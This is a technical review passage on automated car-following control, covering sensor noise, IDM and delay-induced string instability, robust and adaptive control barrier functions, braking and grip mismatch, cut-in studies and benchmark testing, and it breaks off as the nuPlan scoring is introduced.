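Radar measures distance and relative speed. The automotive radars in *Continuous-time Radar-inertial Odometry for Automotive Radars* (2022) are accurate to 0.5 m or 1% of the distance, whichever is larger. *An RLS-Based Instantaneous Velocity Estimator for Extended Radar Tracking* (2020) used a long-range Continental radar with a resolution of 0.4 m in position and 0.12 m/s in speed. The low-power radar in *Towards Robust Velocity and Position Estimation of Opponents for Autonomous Racing* (2023) had typical errors of 0.21 m and 0.39 m/s behind a car driving at up to 3 m/s.

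In ordinary traffic, radar errors seem to average out. *Estimating adaptive cruise control model parameters from on-board radar units* (2019) compared a production SUV's radar with GPS during 15 minutes of freeway driving. The differences between the radar and GPS measurements were centred close to zero for both gap and relative speed.

Individual readings can be much worse than the datasheet suggests. *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets* (2025) points out that manufacturers usually state accuracy for strong reflectors in controlled conditions. If the signal-to-noise ratio falls to a quarter of its original value, the error doubles. In *er.autopilot 1.0* (2023), a race car's combined sensors misplaced another car within 100 m by up to about 10 m along the track, although a few metres of this came from comparing different points on the car.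 Beyond 100 m, where only radar detected the other car, the largest error was 98 m.

A lidar measures distance precisely by timing reflected light, but an ordinary one has to calculate speed from successive distances. If each distance has a random error of 3 cm and the lidar scans ten times a second, the calculated speed is typically off by about 0.4 m/s. A single camera can estimate distance from the apparent width of the car ahead, but the estimate depends on the car's assumed width. If the assumed width is 1.8 m and the car is 2 m wide, the estimate will be 54 m when the car is 60 m away.

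### From measurement error to jerk

IDM is much more sensitive to errors in the leader's speed than to errors in the gap. From the partial derivatives used for the string stability criterion, at 15 m/s with a = 1 m/s² and T = 1 s, the commanded acceleration changes by 0.69 m/s² for each 1 m/s of error in the leader's speed and by 0.11 m/s² for each metre of error in the gap. A gap error of half a metre therefore hardly matters, but a speed error of 0.5 m/s changes the command by 0.35 m/s².

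A constant error shifts the gap at which the car settles. If the radar always reads the leader's speed 0.5 m/s too high, a car using IDM settles at 14.2 m instead of 17.4 m. Passengers would not notice, because the ride stays smooth.

An error that changes with every reading causes jerk instead. Suppose the speed errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, and the controller updates ten times a second. The command then has a standard deviation of 0.35 m/s², and the change from one command to the next has a standard deviation of √2 · 0.35, or 0.49 m/s². Dividing by the 0.1 s between updates gives a typical jerk of 4.9 m/s³. In about three quarters of the steps, the jerk exceeds the 1.5 m/s³ that *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies* calls comfortable, even though both cars are meant to hold a constant speed.

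Raising a to 2 m/s² made the line of cars string-stable in the earlier example, but it increases the typical jerk to 6.9 m/s³, because the stronger response that damps disturbances also amplifies sensor noise.

The sensitivity is far greater at short gaps. In the 120 km/h cut-in with a 10 m gap, IDM brakes at 12.5 m/s². If the radar reads the other car's speed 1 m/s too low, the command rises to 24 m/s². The cruise-control model brakes more gently here, but its command follows the estimate of the leader's acceleration almost one for one. Calculating that acceleration from speed readings taken ten times a second, with independent errors of 0.12 m/s, gives an error of about 1.7 m/s².

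### What smoothing costs

The simplest remedy is to average the last few readings. Averaging n readings divides the jerk from independent errors by n, but adds a delay of (n − 1)/2 steps. The table continues the example with a = 1 m/s². Its last column shows the extra gap a car needs at 30 m/s, which is the distance it travels during the added delay.

| Readings averaged | Typical jerk | Steps above 1.5 m/s³ | Added delay | Extra gap at 30 m/s |
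|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 m/s³ | 76% | None | None |
| 4 | 1.2 m/s³ | 22% | 0.15 s | 4.5 m |
| 7 | 0.7 m/s³ | 3% | 0.30 s | 9 m |
| 10 | 0.5 m/s³ | 0.2% | 0.45 s | 13.5 m |

Averaging does not remove an error that persists for many seconds, such as a camera's wrong assumption about a car's width. A better sensor avoids the trade-off. With independent speed errors of 0.12 m/s, the typical jerk is about 1.2 m/s³ without smoothing.

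A jerk limit has to come with a method for measuring jerk. *A phase-aware AI car-following model for electric vehicles with adaptive cruise control* (2025) reports jerk for combustion cars ranging from −4 to 4 m/s³ in the raw data and from −0.8 to 0.8 m/s³ after filtering. The same drive can therefore break a limit of 1.5 m/s³ before filtering and satisfy it afterward.

### How much delay a line of cars can tolerate

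A delayed follower responds to a gap and speeds that have since changed, so it tends to correct too late and then too much. Ma, Pagilla and Darbha (2025), in *Parasitic actuation lag limits the minimum employable time headway*, calculate how long the time gap has to be to prevent disturbances from growing. Their law for ordinary cruise control is

u = k_x·(s − s0 − T·v) + k_v·(v_l − v)

and the car carries out each command after a delay τ_d. The ratio of follower to leader oscillation now contains the sine and cosine of ω·τ_d. Replacing the sine with its upper limit ω·τ_d and the cosine with 1 gives a sufficient condition for string stability:

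[1 − 2·τ_d·(k_v + k_x·T)]·ω² + k_x·[T·(k_x·T + 2·k_v) − 2] ≥ 0

This holds at every frequency if neither bracket is negative, which means

k_v + k_x·T ≤ 1/(2·τ_d)

T·(k_x·T + 2·k_v) ≥ 2

The lower inequality is the familiar criterion without delay, and it requires the gains to be large enough. Delay adds the upper inequality, which requires them to be small enough. Dividing the lower one by 2T gives k_v + k_x·T/2 ≥ 1/T, so k_v + k_x·T must be greater than 1/T. Both inequalities can therefore hold only if

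T > 2·τ_d

Suitable gains exist for every time gap above this threshold. The theorem does not prove that every shorter time gap fails, although Ma and colleagues call the threshold a minimum.

*Investigating the Relationship between Freeway Rear-end Crash Rates and Macroscopically Modelled Reaction* (2020) cites a 1965 criterion that a driver's reaction time multiplied by sensitivity must not exceed 0.5. When k_x is close to zero, the upper inequality gives the same criterion, with k_v as the sensitivity.

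*Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* also arrives at T > 2·τ_d for a similar law, and puts the delay of cruise-control systems at 0.5 to 1 s. The time gap would therefore have to exceed 1 to 2 s. Drivers can usually choose settings from 0.8 to 2.2 s, so the shortest settings are too short. The response times of roughly 2 s in the *openACC* road tests would require a time gap above about 4 s if they were pure delay. They probably also reflect controllers that are designed to respond slowly, because the method compares the car's acceleration with the speed difference and cannot separate a slow response from a delayed one. *Jam-avoiding adaptive cruise control (ACC) and its impact on traffic dynamics*, an earlier simulation study, assumed a negligible response time.

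IDM is similarly sensitive to delay. At 15 m/s with a = 2 m/s² and T = 1 s, the line is string-stable without delay but, by the same frequency calculation, becomes unstable at a delay of about 0.48 s. Averaging seven readings would add 0.3 s of delay. For another model, *A car-following framework for traffic instability and lane changes* (2025) found a critical reaction time of about 0.7 s by both linear analysis and simulation, and a shorter one in denser traffic.

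Delay also limits the safety filter's time-gap barrier. With T = 1.5 s and γ = 1 per second, a line of cars that all use the maximum acceleration the barrier allows is string-stable only up to a delay of about 0.5 s.

More information about the traffic ahead allows shorter time gaps. If the leader transmits its acceleration and the follower multiplies it by a gain k_a below 1, the minimum string-stable time gap falls from 2·τ_d to 2·τ_d/(1 + k_a). With a delay of 0.5 s and k_a = 0.5, that is 0.67 s instead of 1 s. Using the accelerations of two cars ahead, each with a gain of 0.25, reduces it to 0.44 s. But during its 0.5 s delay, a car travels farther than a 0.44 s time gap allows, so the line of cars would be string-stable but not safely spaced.

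Noise can also create traffic waves when there is no delay. *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* describes long stop-and-go waves in a model that satisfies the stability criterion but has random noise added to its acceleration. *Noise-induced stop-and-go traffic dynamics* (2025) found that uniform traffic changes into stop-and-go traffic as the noise increases. In its simulations of 22 cars on a 231 m circuit, a stronger control response and a bias towards acceleration suppressed the waves, although a stronger response also amplifies sensor noise.

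### The Human Driver Model

Human drivers have reaction times of around 1 s, yet many follow at time gaps of about that length without causing waves or collisions. Treiber and colleagues explain this with the Human Driver Model, which adds delay and estimation errors to a car-following model such as IDM and lets the driver compensate by anticipating.

The estimation errors grow with distance. The driver typically misjudges the gap by 5% and the approach rate by 0.01 m/s for each metre of gap, so at 60 m the errors are typically 3 m and 0.6 m/s. They also persist for about 20 s, so a driver who underestimates the gap now will probably still do so a moment later. Persistent errors cause little jerk, only about 0.15 m/s³ in the IDM example at 15 m/s.

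To compensate for a reaction time T′, the driver projects the old observations forward. The gap becomes s − T′·Δv, the driver's own speed becomes v + T′ times the current acceleration, and the approach rate stays the same. If a driver saw a gap of 60 m one second ago and was closing at 5 m/s, the model uses 55 m. The driver also responds to several cars ahead by adding IDM's braking terms for each. The added terms would lengthen the settled gap by up to 28%, so the model reduces s0 and T to cancel the effect.

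Treiber and colleagues simulated 100 cars, with a desired time gap of T = 1.5 s and no estimation errors, behind a leader that slowed from 15.3 to 14 m/s. When drivers watched only the car directly ahead, the line was stable up to a reaction time of 0.8 s. When they watched five cars ahead, it was stable up to 1.3 s, and collisions began only above 1.8 s, which is longer than the actual time gap of 1.68 s.

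Their definition of stability is more lenient than the frequency criterion. It requires only that accelerations stay below 2 m/s² and have almost died out by the end of the run. By the frequency criterion, this line is slightly unstable at 14 m/s even without delay. The fastest-growing oscillation gains about 0.4% per car.

The projection is easy to copy in an automated car because it needs no extra sensor. In the simulations, updating every 2 s had about the same effect as a reaction time of 1 s, while any interval below 0.2 s made almost no difference.

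### Margins for bounded errors

Noise is easiest to handle in a safety filter when the errors have a known maximum. The filter can then assume the worst values that fit the readings. For the stopping-distance barrier, these are a gap that is shorter than measured by the largest gap error e_s and a leader that is slower by the largest speed error e_l. The required gap grows by

e_s + (2·v_l·e_l − e_l²) / (2B_l)

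If the sensor errors are at most 0.5 m in distance and 0.5 m/s in speed, the margin is 2.4 m for a leader travelling at 30 m/s with B_l = 8 m/s². Delay requires a larger margin. Averaging seven readings adds 0.3 s, the update interval adds 0.1 s and the brake delay adds 0.5 s, for a total of 0.9 s, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 27 m.

Measurement-robust control barrier functions extend this idea to more complicated systems. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) introduced them for cameras and other sensors whose readings a neural network interprets. The filter evaluates the barrier condition at the estimated state and tightens it by an amount that depends on how large the estimation error could be. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Cosner, Singletary and colleagues tested the approach on a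 Segway with a stereo camera.

Rober, Jia and How (2026) compare several such filters in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*. They find that as the error grows, filters that add a margin at the estimated state start to allow collisions. Filters that look for one action that is safe in every possible state can instead hesitate in front of an obstacle, because some possible positions require steering left and others require steering right.

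The new filter assumes the worst case only for the part of the condition that does not depend on the chosen action. In 1,000 simulated quadrotor flights at the higher of two error levels, it allowed no collisions or other violations, while a standard barrier allowed them in 17.7% of flights and an earlier filter that adapts its margin in 15.7%. A faster version of the new filter with a learned margin also allowed none, but it has no formal guarantee.

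Car-following avoids the steering problem, because braking harder helps wherever the leader really is. With the time-gap barrier, the action also has the same effect on h in every state, so the method of Rober and colleagues loses nothing. If the car knows its own speed exactly and e_l is the largest error in relative speed, the ceiling becomes

u ≤ [v_l − v + γ·(s − s0 − T·v) − e_l − γ·e_s] / T

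With T = 1.5 s, γ = 1 per second and errors of up to 0.5 m and 0.5 m/s, this margin lowers the ceiling by 0.67 m/s². A car driving at the ceiling settles 1 m farther back if its readings are exact. Noise still affects braking, because the ceiling changes by 0.67 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed error, almost as much as IDM's command does. The filter therefore needs smoothing as well as a margin.

### Predicting through the delay

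A filter can compensate for part of the delay by predicting where the car will be when the command takes effect. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) applies this to cruise control. The controller stores the commands that have not yet taken effect, uses them to predict the state at the end of the delay, and checks the barrier at that predicted state. The prediction therefore includes any braking already commanded, whereas a fixed allowance for reaction time assumes that the car keeps its speed during the delay.

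In the simulation, the car starts at 20 m/s, 105 m behind a leader travelling at a constant 14 m/s. Commands take 1.2 s to act, and acceleration and braking must stay within 1.96 m/s². The barrier is

h = s − s0 − T·v − (v_l − v)² / (2 · 1.96 m/s²)

with T = 1.8 s and s0 = 3 m. A filter that ignored the delay broke both the distance limit and the acceleration limit. With an exact prediction, the car kept both and behaved as it would have without the delay, except that each command was sent 1.2 s earlier.

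Kiss and colleagues then made the controller assume a delay of 0.6 s, half the true value. At the start, when the gap is closing at 6 m/s, this puts the predicted gap off by about 3.6 m. With the predictor alone, the car broke the distance limit. When they added a safety term that is largest near the boundary and shrinks away from it, the car kept both limits.

The theorem guarantees that the original limits hold if the effect of the prediction error on the controller stays below a chosen bound. For larger errors, it guarantees only that the system stays within a wider set of states, which may include gaps shorter than intended. The designer has to check separately that there is always a command that satisfies both limits, and adding the safety term can make this harder.

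The method also assumes exact measurements of the current gap and speeds and, in this example, that the leader never brakes. It can predict the car's own motion during the delay, but not whether the leader will brake. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s² throughout the 1.2 s delay, it ends up 5.8 m closer than predicted. When both cars are travelling at 14 m/s, the barrier allows a gap of 28 m, but the following car needs 67 m to stop, including the distance it covers during the delay. A leader braking at 8 m/s² stops in 12 m, so the cars would collide. A car that has to allow for such a stop still needs the stopping-distance barrier.

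### Missed and false detections

A margin can cover an error in the measured gap if the error has a known maximum. If the sensors miss the leader, a car-following formula gives the same output as for an empty road, and no finite margin covers that error. The car can keep using the leader's last known position and speed for a while, which turns a short miss into a delay. This works only if misses have a maximum duration.

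*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models noise and missed detections separately. The sensors switch at random between detecting the leader and missing it. In the milder setting, they miss the leader 11% of the time, and each miss lasts 0.25 s on average. The model sets no upper limit on the length of a miss. An hour of driving would contain about 1,600 misses, and about 29 of them would last longer than a second.

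One paper tested IDM, a rule-based controller, a learned controller and its own design in simulation. All four coped with the milder setting, although the learned controller's acceleration was the most erratic. When the sensors missed an unsteady leader 43% of the time, only the paper's own design avoided a collision. That design uses different gains depending on whether the sensors detect the leader, and during a miss it responds only to the difference in speed.

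This result assumes, generously, that the car still receives a noisy estimate of relative speed while it cannot detect the leader's position. The proof bounds only the average squared error, so a single run could still end in a collision. The proof also requires the designer to know in advance how often detection failures begin and end, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that these rates vary with weather, traffic and light.

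A false detection can cause unnecessary braking. If a radar falsely detects a stationary object 60 m ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s, IDM commands 44 m/s² of braking, so the car brakes as hard as it can. If the false detection lasts for a second, braking at 8 m/s² slows the car by 29 km/h and endangers anyone following closely. A filter that always applies the lower of two accelerations lets this command through, even if the learned policy's own action was sensible.

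Unexpected braking also occurs in cars on the road. In February 2022, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of it. The complaints show that drivers experience the problem, but not how often it occurs per kilometre or whether a false detection caused each case.

The usual remedy for false detections is to wait for confirmation. A radar that scans 20 times a second and reports a false object in one scan out of 1,000 produces 72 false objects an hour. Requiring three detections in a row would add 0.1 s of delay and, if the errors were independent, reduce this to about one false object in 14,000 hours. But reflections from a bridge or a road sign can persist from scan to scan, so the real improvement would be smaller. The rule also makes misses more likely. A radar that detects a real car in 90% of scans detects it three times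 in a row only 73% of the time.

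## Allowing for model mismatch: brakes, road grip and other drivers

The stopping-distance barrier depends on the follower's braking B and the leader's hardest braking B_l. Better sensors do not help here, because no sensor measures these values and steady driving gives no evidence of them. If the real values differ from the assumed ones, which is called model mismatch, the proof still holds for the model but no longer applies to the car. Model mismatch can also come from the road or from other drivers.

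### Five assumptions that fail on the road

If two cars are travelling at 30 m/s and both brake at 8 m/s², with a reaction time of 1 s and s0 = 2 m, the follower needs a gap of 32 m under the safe-distance inequality. Each row of the table changes one of these assumptions.

| Assumption | How it fails | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| The follower brakes at 8 m/s² | It manages only 5 m/s² on a wet road | 66 m |
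| Full braking starts right after the reaction time | The braking force takes 1.1 s to build up | 48 m |
| The leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | It brakes at 10 m/s² | 43 m |
| The leader stops by braking | It hits an obstacle and stops almost at once | 88 m |
| The cars start at a safe gap | Another car moves in 10 m ahead | 32 m, but only 10 m is there |

The follower's maximum deceleration depends on its tyres, its load and the road. If the brakes rather than the tyres set the limit, adding 400 kg to a 1,650 kg car reduces its maximum deceleration from 8 to 6.4 m/s².

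The build-up time of 1.1 s comes from *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026). Their model of an electric test car limits the braking force to 14.1 kN and its rate of change to 12.8 kN per second. Their safety calculation includes this rate limit, but the bounded-gain theorem for learned corrections ignores both the rate limit and saturation, which occurs when a command exceeds what the brakes can deliver.

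A follower needs the longest following distance when the leader crashes. A follower 32 m behind would travel 30 m before it started to brake, and would hit the wreck at almost full speed. RSS and the UN rules set their distances for a leader that stops by braking, not for one that crashes.

Unlike the other failures, a cut-in can happen even if the car has kept a longer gap. IDM then commands harder braking than any car can deliver, and a barrier filter can only restore the gap over the following seconds.

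### Two cars on a wet road

The first row of the table deserves a closer look. The follower keeps 32 m because its controller assumes braking of 8 m/s², but its tyres deliver only 5 m/s². At time zero, the leader brakes at 8 m/s². From 1 s onwards, while both cars are moving, the gap is

s(t) = 32 − 4t² + 2.5·(t − 1)²

Setting this to zero gives 1.5t² + 5t − 34.5 = 0, so the cars collide after 3.4 s. By then the leader has slowed to 2.7 m/s, but the follower is still at 17.9 m/s. The closing speed is 15.2 m/s, or 55 km/h.

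To avoid this, the follower needs

2 + 30 + 30²/(2·5) − 30²/(2·8) = 66 m

which is slightly more than twice the gap it kept. If both cars drove more slowly instead, 32 m would be enough up to about 18 m/s, or 65 km/h.

Smaller errors also have serious consequences, as the next table shows for the same 32 m gap.

| Follower's real braking | Closing speed at impact | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | No collision | 32 m |
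| 7 m/s² | 9.2 m/s | 40 m |
| 6 m/s² | 13.3 m/s | 51 m |
| 5 m/s² | 15.2 m/s | 66 m |
| 4 m/s² | 17.0 m/s | 88 m |

Overestimating the car's braking deceleration by 1 m/s² leads to a collision at 33 km/h. Without the 2 m of s0, the gap is only 6 m too short, but a car braking at 7 m/s² is still travelling at 9.2 m/s (33 km/h) when it is 6 m from stopping.

The example is pessimistic, because a wet road would normally weaken the leader's braking too. If the leader braked at 6 m/s², the required gap would be 47 m, and a follower starting 32 m behind would hit it at a closing speed of 9.7 m/s. If both cars braked at 5 m/s², 32 m would again be enough. The danger comes from the difference in braking between the cars, for example when the leader has newer tyres or is still on a dry stretch. A designer should therefore be careful about lowering B_l in the rain, because a lower B_l shortens the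 required gap.

### When the filter assumes the wrong grip

Sahin and colleagues measured how much error in the road grip value a safety filter can tolerate. Their filter keeps a car within a corridor while it drives near the limit of its grip. This task differs from car-following, but both depend on road grip, which is unknown. The filter takes as input the friction coefficient, which is the greatest force a tyre can transmit to the road divided by the load on that tyre. A single learned filter covers coefficients from 0.4 to 2.0.

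In simulation, the car stayed in the corridor as long as the assumed coefficient was within about 0.10 of the true one. With a true value of 0.92, an error of 0.20 in either direction made the car leave the corridor in 40 to 43% of runs, and an error of 0.30 did so in about 90%. On a more slippery surface, with a true value of 0.72, overestimating the coefficient by 0.20 made the car leave the corridor in 73% of runs, compared with 17% for underestimating it by the same amount.

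In car-following, mistaking a friction coefficient of 0.72 for 0.92 would understate the stopping distance from 30 m/s by about 14 m. Underestimating the follower's grip is less of a problem than in cornering, because it only lengthens the gap.

A simple remedy is to use the most cautious result for any grip within 10% of the estimate. When the estimate was correct, this version also had no failures, and on unfamiliar tracks it was only about 3% slower than the filter without a margin. But that filter already tolerated errors about as large as the margin, and Sahin and colleagues do not report how the cautious version performs with larger ones.

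They also drove a full-size car on a dry test site with a friction coefficient of 0.92, while the filter assumed values from 0.80 to 1.00. The car's centre of gravity stayed in the corridor every time, even when a professional driver tried to leave it. The errors in assumed friction were within or close to the range that caused no failures in simulation, so the trials do not show what happens on a wet road. The car's measured acceleration also differed from the model's by up to 3.2 m/s² in some directions, even though the researchers had measured the site's grip.

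### Robust and adaptive barriers

The two main ways to handle an unknown parameter are robust and adaptive barriers. A robust barrier allows only actions that are safe for every value within known bounds. An adaptive barrier estimates the value while driving and either becomes less conservative as the estimate improves or relies on the estimate directly. Two recent papers compare these approaches on cruise control.

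| | Liu and colleagues, August 2025 | Kamaldar, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Air drag and the leader's typical speed | Three coefficients for rolling resistance and drag |
| Known bounds | Drag coefficient of 0.1 to 0.6 kg/m, leader at 20 to 32 m/s | A limit on the combined size of the coefficients |
| Change over time | Constant, plus disturbances of up to 2 m/s² in acceleration and 5 m/s in the leader's speed | Constant; slow change is left for later work |
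| Braking limit in the simulation | 6.1 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Distance to keep | Time gap of 1.8 s, plus 0.5 m in the filter | Time gap of 1.8 s |

*Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (Liu, Alan and colleagues, 2025) combines estimation with a margin. At each step, the program compares the car's actual motion with the predicted motion and discards any parameter value that could explain the difference only through a disturbance larger than the stated maximum. The filter then adds a margin for the values that remain. The guarantee holds even if the estimate never reaches the true value, as long as the true value is never discarded.

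In their simulation, a controller that learned the parameters but had no filter broke the distance limit. The adaptive and worst-case filters both kept within it. The worst-case filter reacted more slowly and had to brake harder from about 7 s onwards.

They also prove that a car starting outside the safe set, as can happen after a cut-in, moves back towards it. However, the theorem does not limit how long this takes or rule out a collision on the way.

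*Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (Kamaldar, 2026) removes the explicit margin and treats the current estimate as correct. To keep this safe, the learning rule changes the estimate faster as the car nears the boundary, and in the direction that makes the filter more conservative. Kamaldar proves that the car then never crosses the boundary, even if the estimate never becomes accurate.

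In the simulation, the car followed a leader whose speed varied between 10 and 18 m/s. With the adaptive filter, the car stayed an average of 0.53 m beyond the required distance, and never less than 0.17 m beyond it. With the worst-case filter, the average margin was 6.27 m and the smallest was 2.81 m.

Most of that difference comes from how the example sets its bounds. The limit on the coefficients' combined size allows negative drag, which would push the car forwards. At 18 m/s, the worst-case filter guards against a forward acceleration of 3.9 m/s² from this effect. Real drag always slows the car, so a filter that assumed zero drag would be safe without learning anything. By the same equations, it would keep only about 1.3 m of extra distance in steady following.

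The drag is also unusually strong, with a coefficient about nine times that in Liu and colleagues' example. At the starting speed of 25 m/s, it slows the car by 2 m/s², almost as much as the brakes can. With Liu and colleagues' resistance, the car would miss the required distance by more than 3 m even if it braked fully from the start. Kamaldar's proof that an allowed action always exists does not include a braking limit, so it does not reveal this problem.

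Neither method addresses the wet-road example, because both treat the effect of a braking command as known and learn only the additional forces. In Liu and colleagues' example, the full range of drag changes the acceleration by about 0.3 m/s² at 30 m/s, whereas the follower on the wet road lacks 3 m/s² of braking.

The braking limit would also be harder to learn than drag. Drag affects a car all the time, but the braking limit can be measured only when the car brakes hard. Even in Kamaldar's example, steady driving provided too little information for the estimates to reach the true values.

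Sudden changes are also a problem for the method of Liu and colleagues, because its set of possible values can only shrink. If a similar method learned road grip on dry asphalt and the car then drove into rain, the method might already have discarded the correct value for the wet road.

Small model errors can also cause violations when a filter has no margin. *Safety Embedded Adaptive Control Using Barrier States* (2025) tested cruise control on a car slowed by less than 0.2 m/s² by unknown rolling resistance. The car broke the 1.8 s limit with a non-adaptive barrier but kept to it with an adaptive one.

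*Auxiliary-Variable Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2025) comes closer to the wet-road case because it changes the braking limit itself. The limit is lower on slippery roads, or falls steadily during the manoeuvre. The filter still found allowed actions and could be tuned to brake earlier when the limit was lower. But the method takes the limit as an input, so the car still needs an estimate of the grip.

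A compromise is to limit the average of the worst few per cent of outcomes instead of the single worst one. *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (Liao and Yang, 2026) does this and learns the noise level during driving, so that the margin adjusts automatically. Its safety bound is a probability for each step, so the risk accumulates over a drive. With ten steps per second, a 0.1% chance of violating the limit at each step would mean 36 expected violations per hour.

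For braking, a designer could start with a cautious value of B and raise it only on recent evidence of good grip. B should return to the cautious value at the first sign of rain, because the next hard stop would be too late to learn that grip has fallen.

### Drivers who differ from the fitted model

Car-following formulas also have to model the drivers around the automated car, and no single set of parameters describes those drivers well. In *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, Wen, Jian and He fitted IDM separately to 264 recordings of people following Waymo's automated cars and 1,376 recordings of people following human drivers. They then sorted most drivers in each set into a calmer group and a more aggressive one.

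In both groups, the fitted maximum acceleration and time gap differed significantly depending on whether the leader was automated, but comfortable deceleration and standstill distance did not. The next table gives the observed time headways.

| Drivers | Behind an automated car | Behind a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Calmer group, mean and standard deviation | 2.75 ± 0.89 s | 2.69 ± 0.81 s |
| Aggressive group, mean and standard deviation | 2.24 ± 0.58 s | 1.98 ± 0.53 s |
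| Share of the sorted drivers in the aggressive group | 56% | 29% |

Within each group, drivers kept slightly more distance behind the automated cars. But more of the drivers behind automated cars were in the aggressive group, so the overall averages are almost the same (2.46 and 2.48 s). The comparison is imperfect because Wen and colleagues grouped the two sets of drivers separately, so "aggressive" may not mean the same thing in both sets.

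Time gaps vary far more between drivers, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.9 s, than between types of leader, where the difference is at most 0.26 s. A simulation that gives every driver the average time gap therefore leaves out the closest followers, who are most likely to hit an automated car that brakes hard.

IDM is also inaccurate after its parameters are fitted. On test recordings of vehicles following automated cars, its predicted gap was typically off by about a quarter. Many of the recordings are too short to contain more than a few of the situations needed to identify IDM's five parameters.

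### Large gaps and cut-ins

The obvious response to this uncertainty is to keep a longer gap. The usual objection is that other drivers will move into it, leaving the car with less distance than before. Studies of trucks give this some support. *Analysis of Car Cut-ins Between Trucks Based on Existing Naturalistic Driving Data* (Sarkar, Engström and Hanowski, 2022) analysed about 18,500 cut-ins from 2.1 million miles of recorded truck driving and found that cut-ins were more likely when the truck kept more than 23.5 m from the vehicle ahead.

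In *Naturalistic Study of Truck Following Behavior*, Nodine, Lam and colleagues (2016) found that vehicles rarely cut in between two trucks 40 m apart or less. They also estimated that crash risk rises considerably when a truck follows less than 1 s behind.

At 30 m/s, a 40 m gap is about 1.3 s. The 32 m gap for equal brakes is shorter than that, but the 66 m gap for the wet road is much longer. These figures may not carry over to cars, since a driver may be more reluctant to cut in between two trucks than between two cars.

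The evidence for automated cars is harder to interpret. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) identified 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars and 3,172 ahead of human drivers in the same traffic recordings. The median gap left behind the merging car was 7.58 m for the Waymo cars and 9.57 m for the human drivers, and the difference remained when they compared cars at similar speeds. But 9.1% of the gaps ahead of Waymo cars were below 5 m, compared with 14.4% ahead of human drivers.

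Whether a 7.58 m gap is unsafe depends on how quickly the automated car reacts. Suppose it is travelling at 45 km/h and the merging car at 52 km/h, speeds close to the medians. If both can brake at 8 m/s², the safe gap is 11 m with a reaction time of 1 s but 5 m with 0.5 s.

Alhuraish and colleagues treat the speed difference as an additional danger. But by their definition of it, the merging car was usually faster, so the gap was growing. Time to collision was defined in only 61 of the 706 cases.

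They also found 4.5 times as many cut-ins ahead of human drivers as ahead of Waymo cars, and suggest that the Waymo cars' larger following gap offers fewer opportunities. The comparison is weak evidence that a larger gap reduces cut-ins, because each recording contains one Waymo car but can contain many human-driven ones. They acknowledge that the larger gap may itself create space for cut-ins, so their advice to add at least 2 m to the safety margin could lead to more of them.

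Even frequent cut-ins would add little time to a journey. Suppose a 5 m car moves into the middle of the 66 m gap at the same speed. The follower now has 30.5 m and must fall back another 35.5 m, which delays it by 1.2 s. With one cut-in every minute, the journey takes about 2% longer. If the follower restores the gap by driving 2 m/s slower than its new leader, it needs 18 s, so it spends 30% of the time below its safe distance. A follower that kept only 32 m might avoid most cut-ins, but on the wet road it would be below its safe distance all the time.

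The stronger objection is that longer gaps reduce road capacity. At 30 m/s, a lane would carry about 1,500 cars per hour if every car kept a 66 m gap, compared with 2,900 at 32 m. A reliable estimate of grip would let cars keep the longer gap only when they need it.

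## Testing the whole controller: simulators, benchmarks and road trials

A car can fail even if its car-following law, filter and brakes each work as intended, because delay, noise and other drivers affect all of them at once. Engineers therefore also test the complete controller in simulation and on the road. The results depend on what they measure and on how the other cars in the test behave.

### What to measure

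| Measurement | Fault it reveals | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest spare distance (gap minus safe distance) | Braking that starts too late or is too weak | The raw gap says little, because 5 m is ample in a queue and far too short at 30 m/s |
| Hardest braking, commanded and achieved | Overreaction, or brakes weaker than the filter assumes | A simulator that caps braking hides impossible commands |
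| Typical and largest jerk | Sensor noise, or a filter that acts abruptly | Smoothing the recorded data lowers the value |
| Growth of a disturbance from car to car | String instability | A short line or a mild disturbance may not show it |
| How often the filter acts, and how large its corrections are | A policy that relies on its filter | A low number may only mean that the test was easy |

These measurements are most useful in combination. Hard braking with plenty of spare distance suggests overreaction, as when IDM responds to a cut-in, while gentle braking as the spare distance runs out suggests a late or weak response. If the filter acts far more often on the road than in simulation, the simulator probably differs from the road in some important way, even if no car has crashed.

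An average over many runs can hide an unsafe one. If a car has 10 m of spare distance in 99 runs and −5 m in another, its average is almost 10 m, even though it was too close to stop safely in that one run.

The tests should also vary the car itself. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* changes the simulated car's mass, air drag, engine response and tyre grip. A controller that passes only with the values it trained on may fail with a full load or on a wet road.

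### An IDM-based planner beats the learned ones

The nuPlan benchmark allows a direct comparison between IDM and learned driving. It tests planners, the programs that choose a car's path and speed. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes its 1,282 hours of recorded human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. The simulator recreates a 15-second scene from these recordings and lets the planner drive one of the cars. In "closed-loop" tests, the car goes where the planner sends it, so early mistakes affect the rest of the scene.

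Closed-loop tests use either non-reactive or reactive traffic. In non-reactive traffic, all other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the tested car does. In reactive traffic, the other vehicles follow the centre of their lane and use IDM to keep their distance.

Each scene receives a score from 0 to 1, which published tables multiply by 100:

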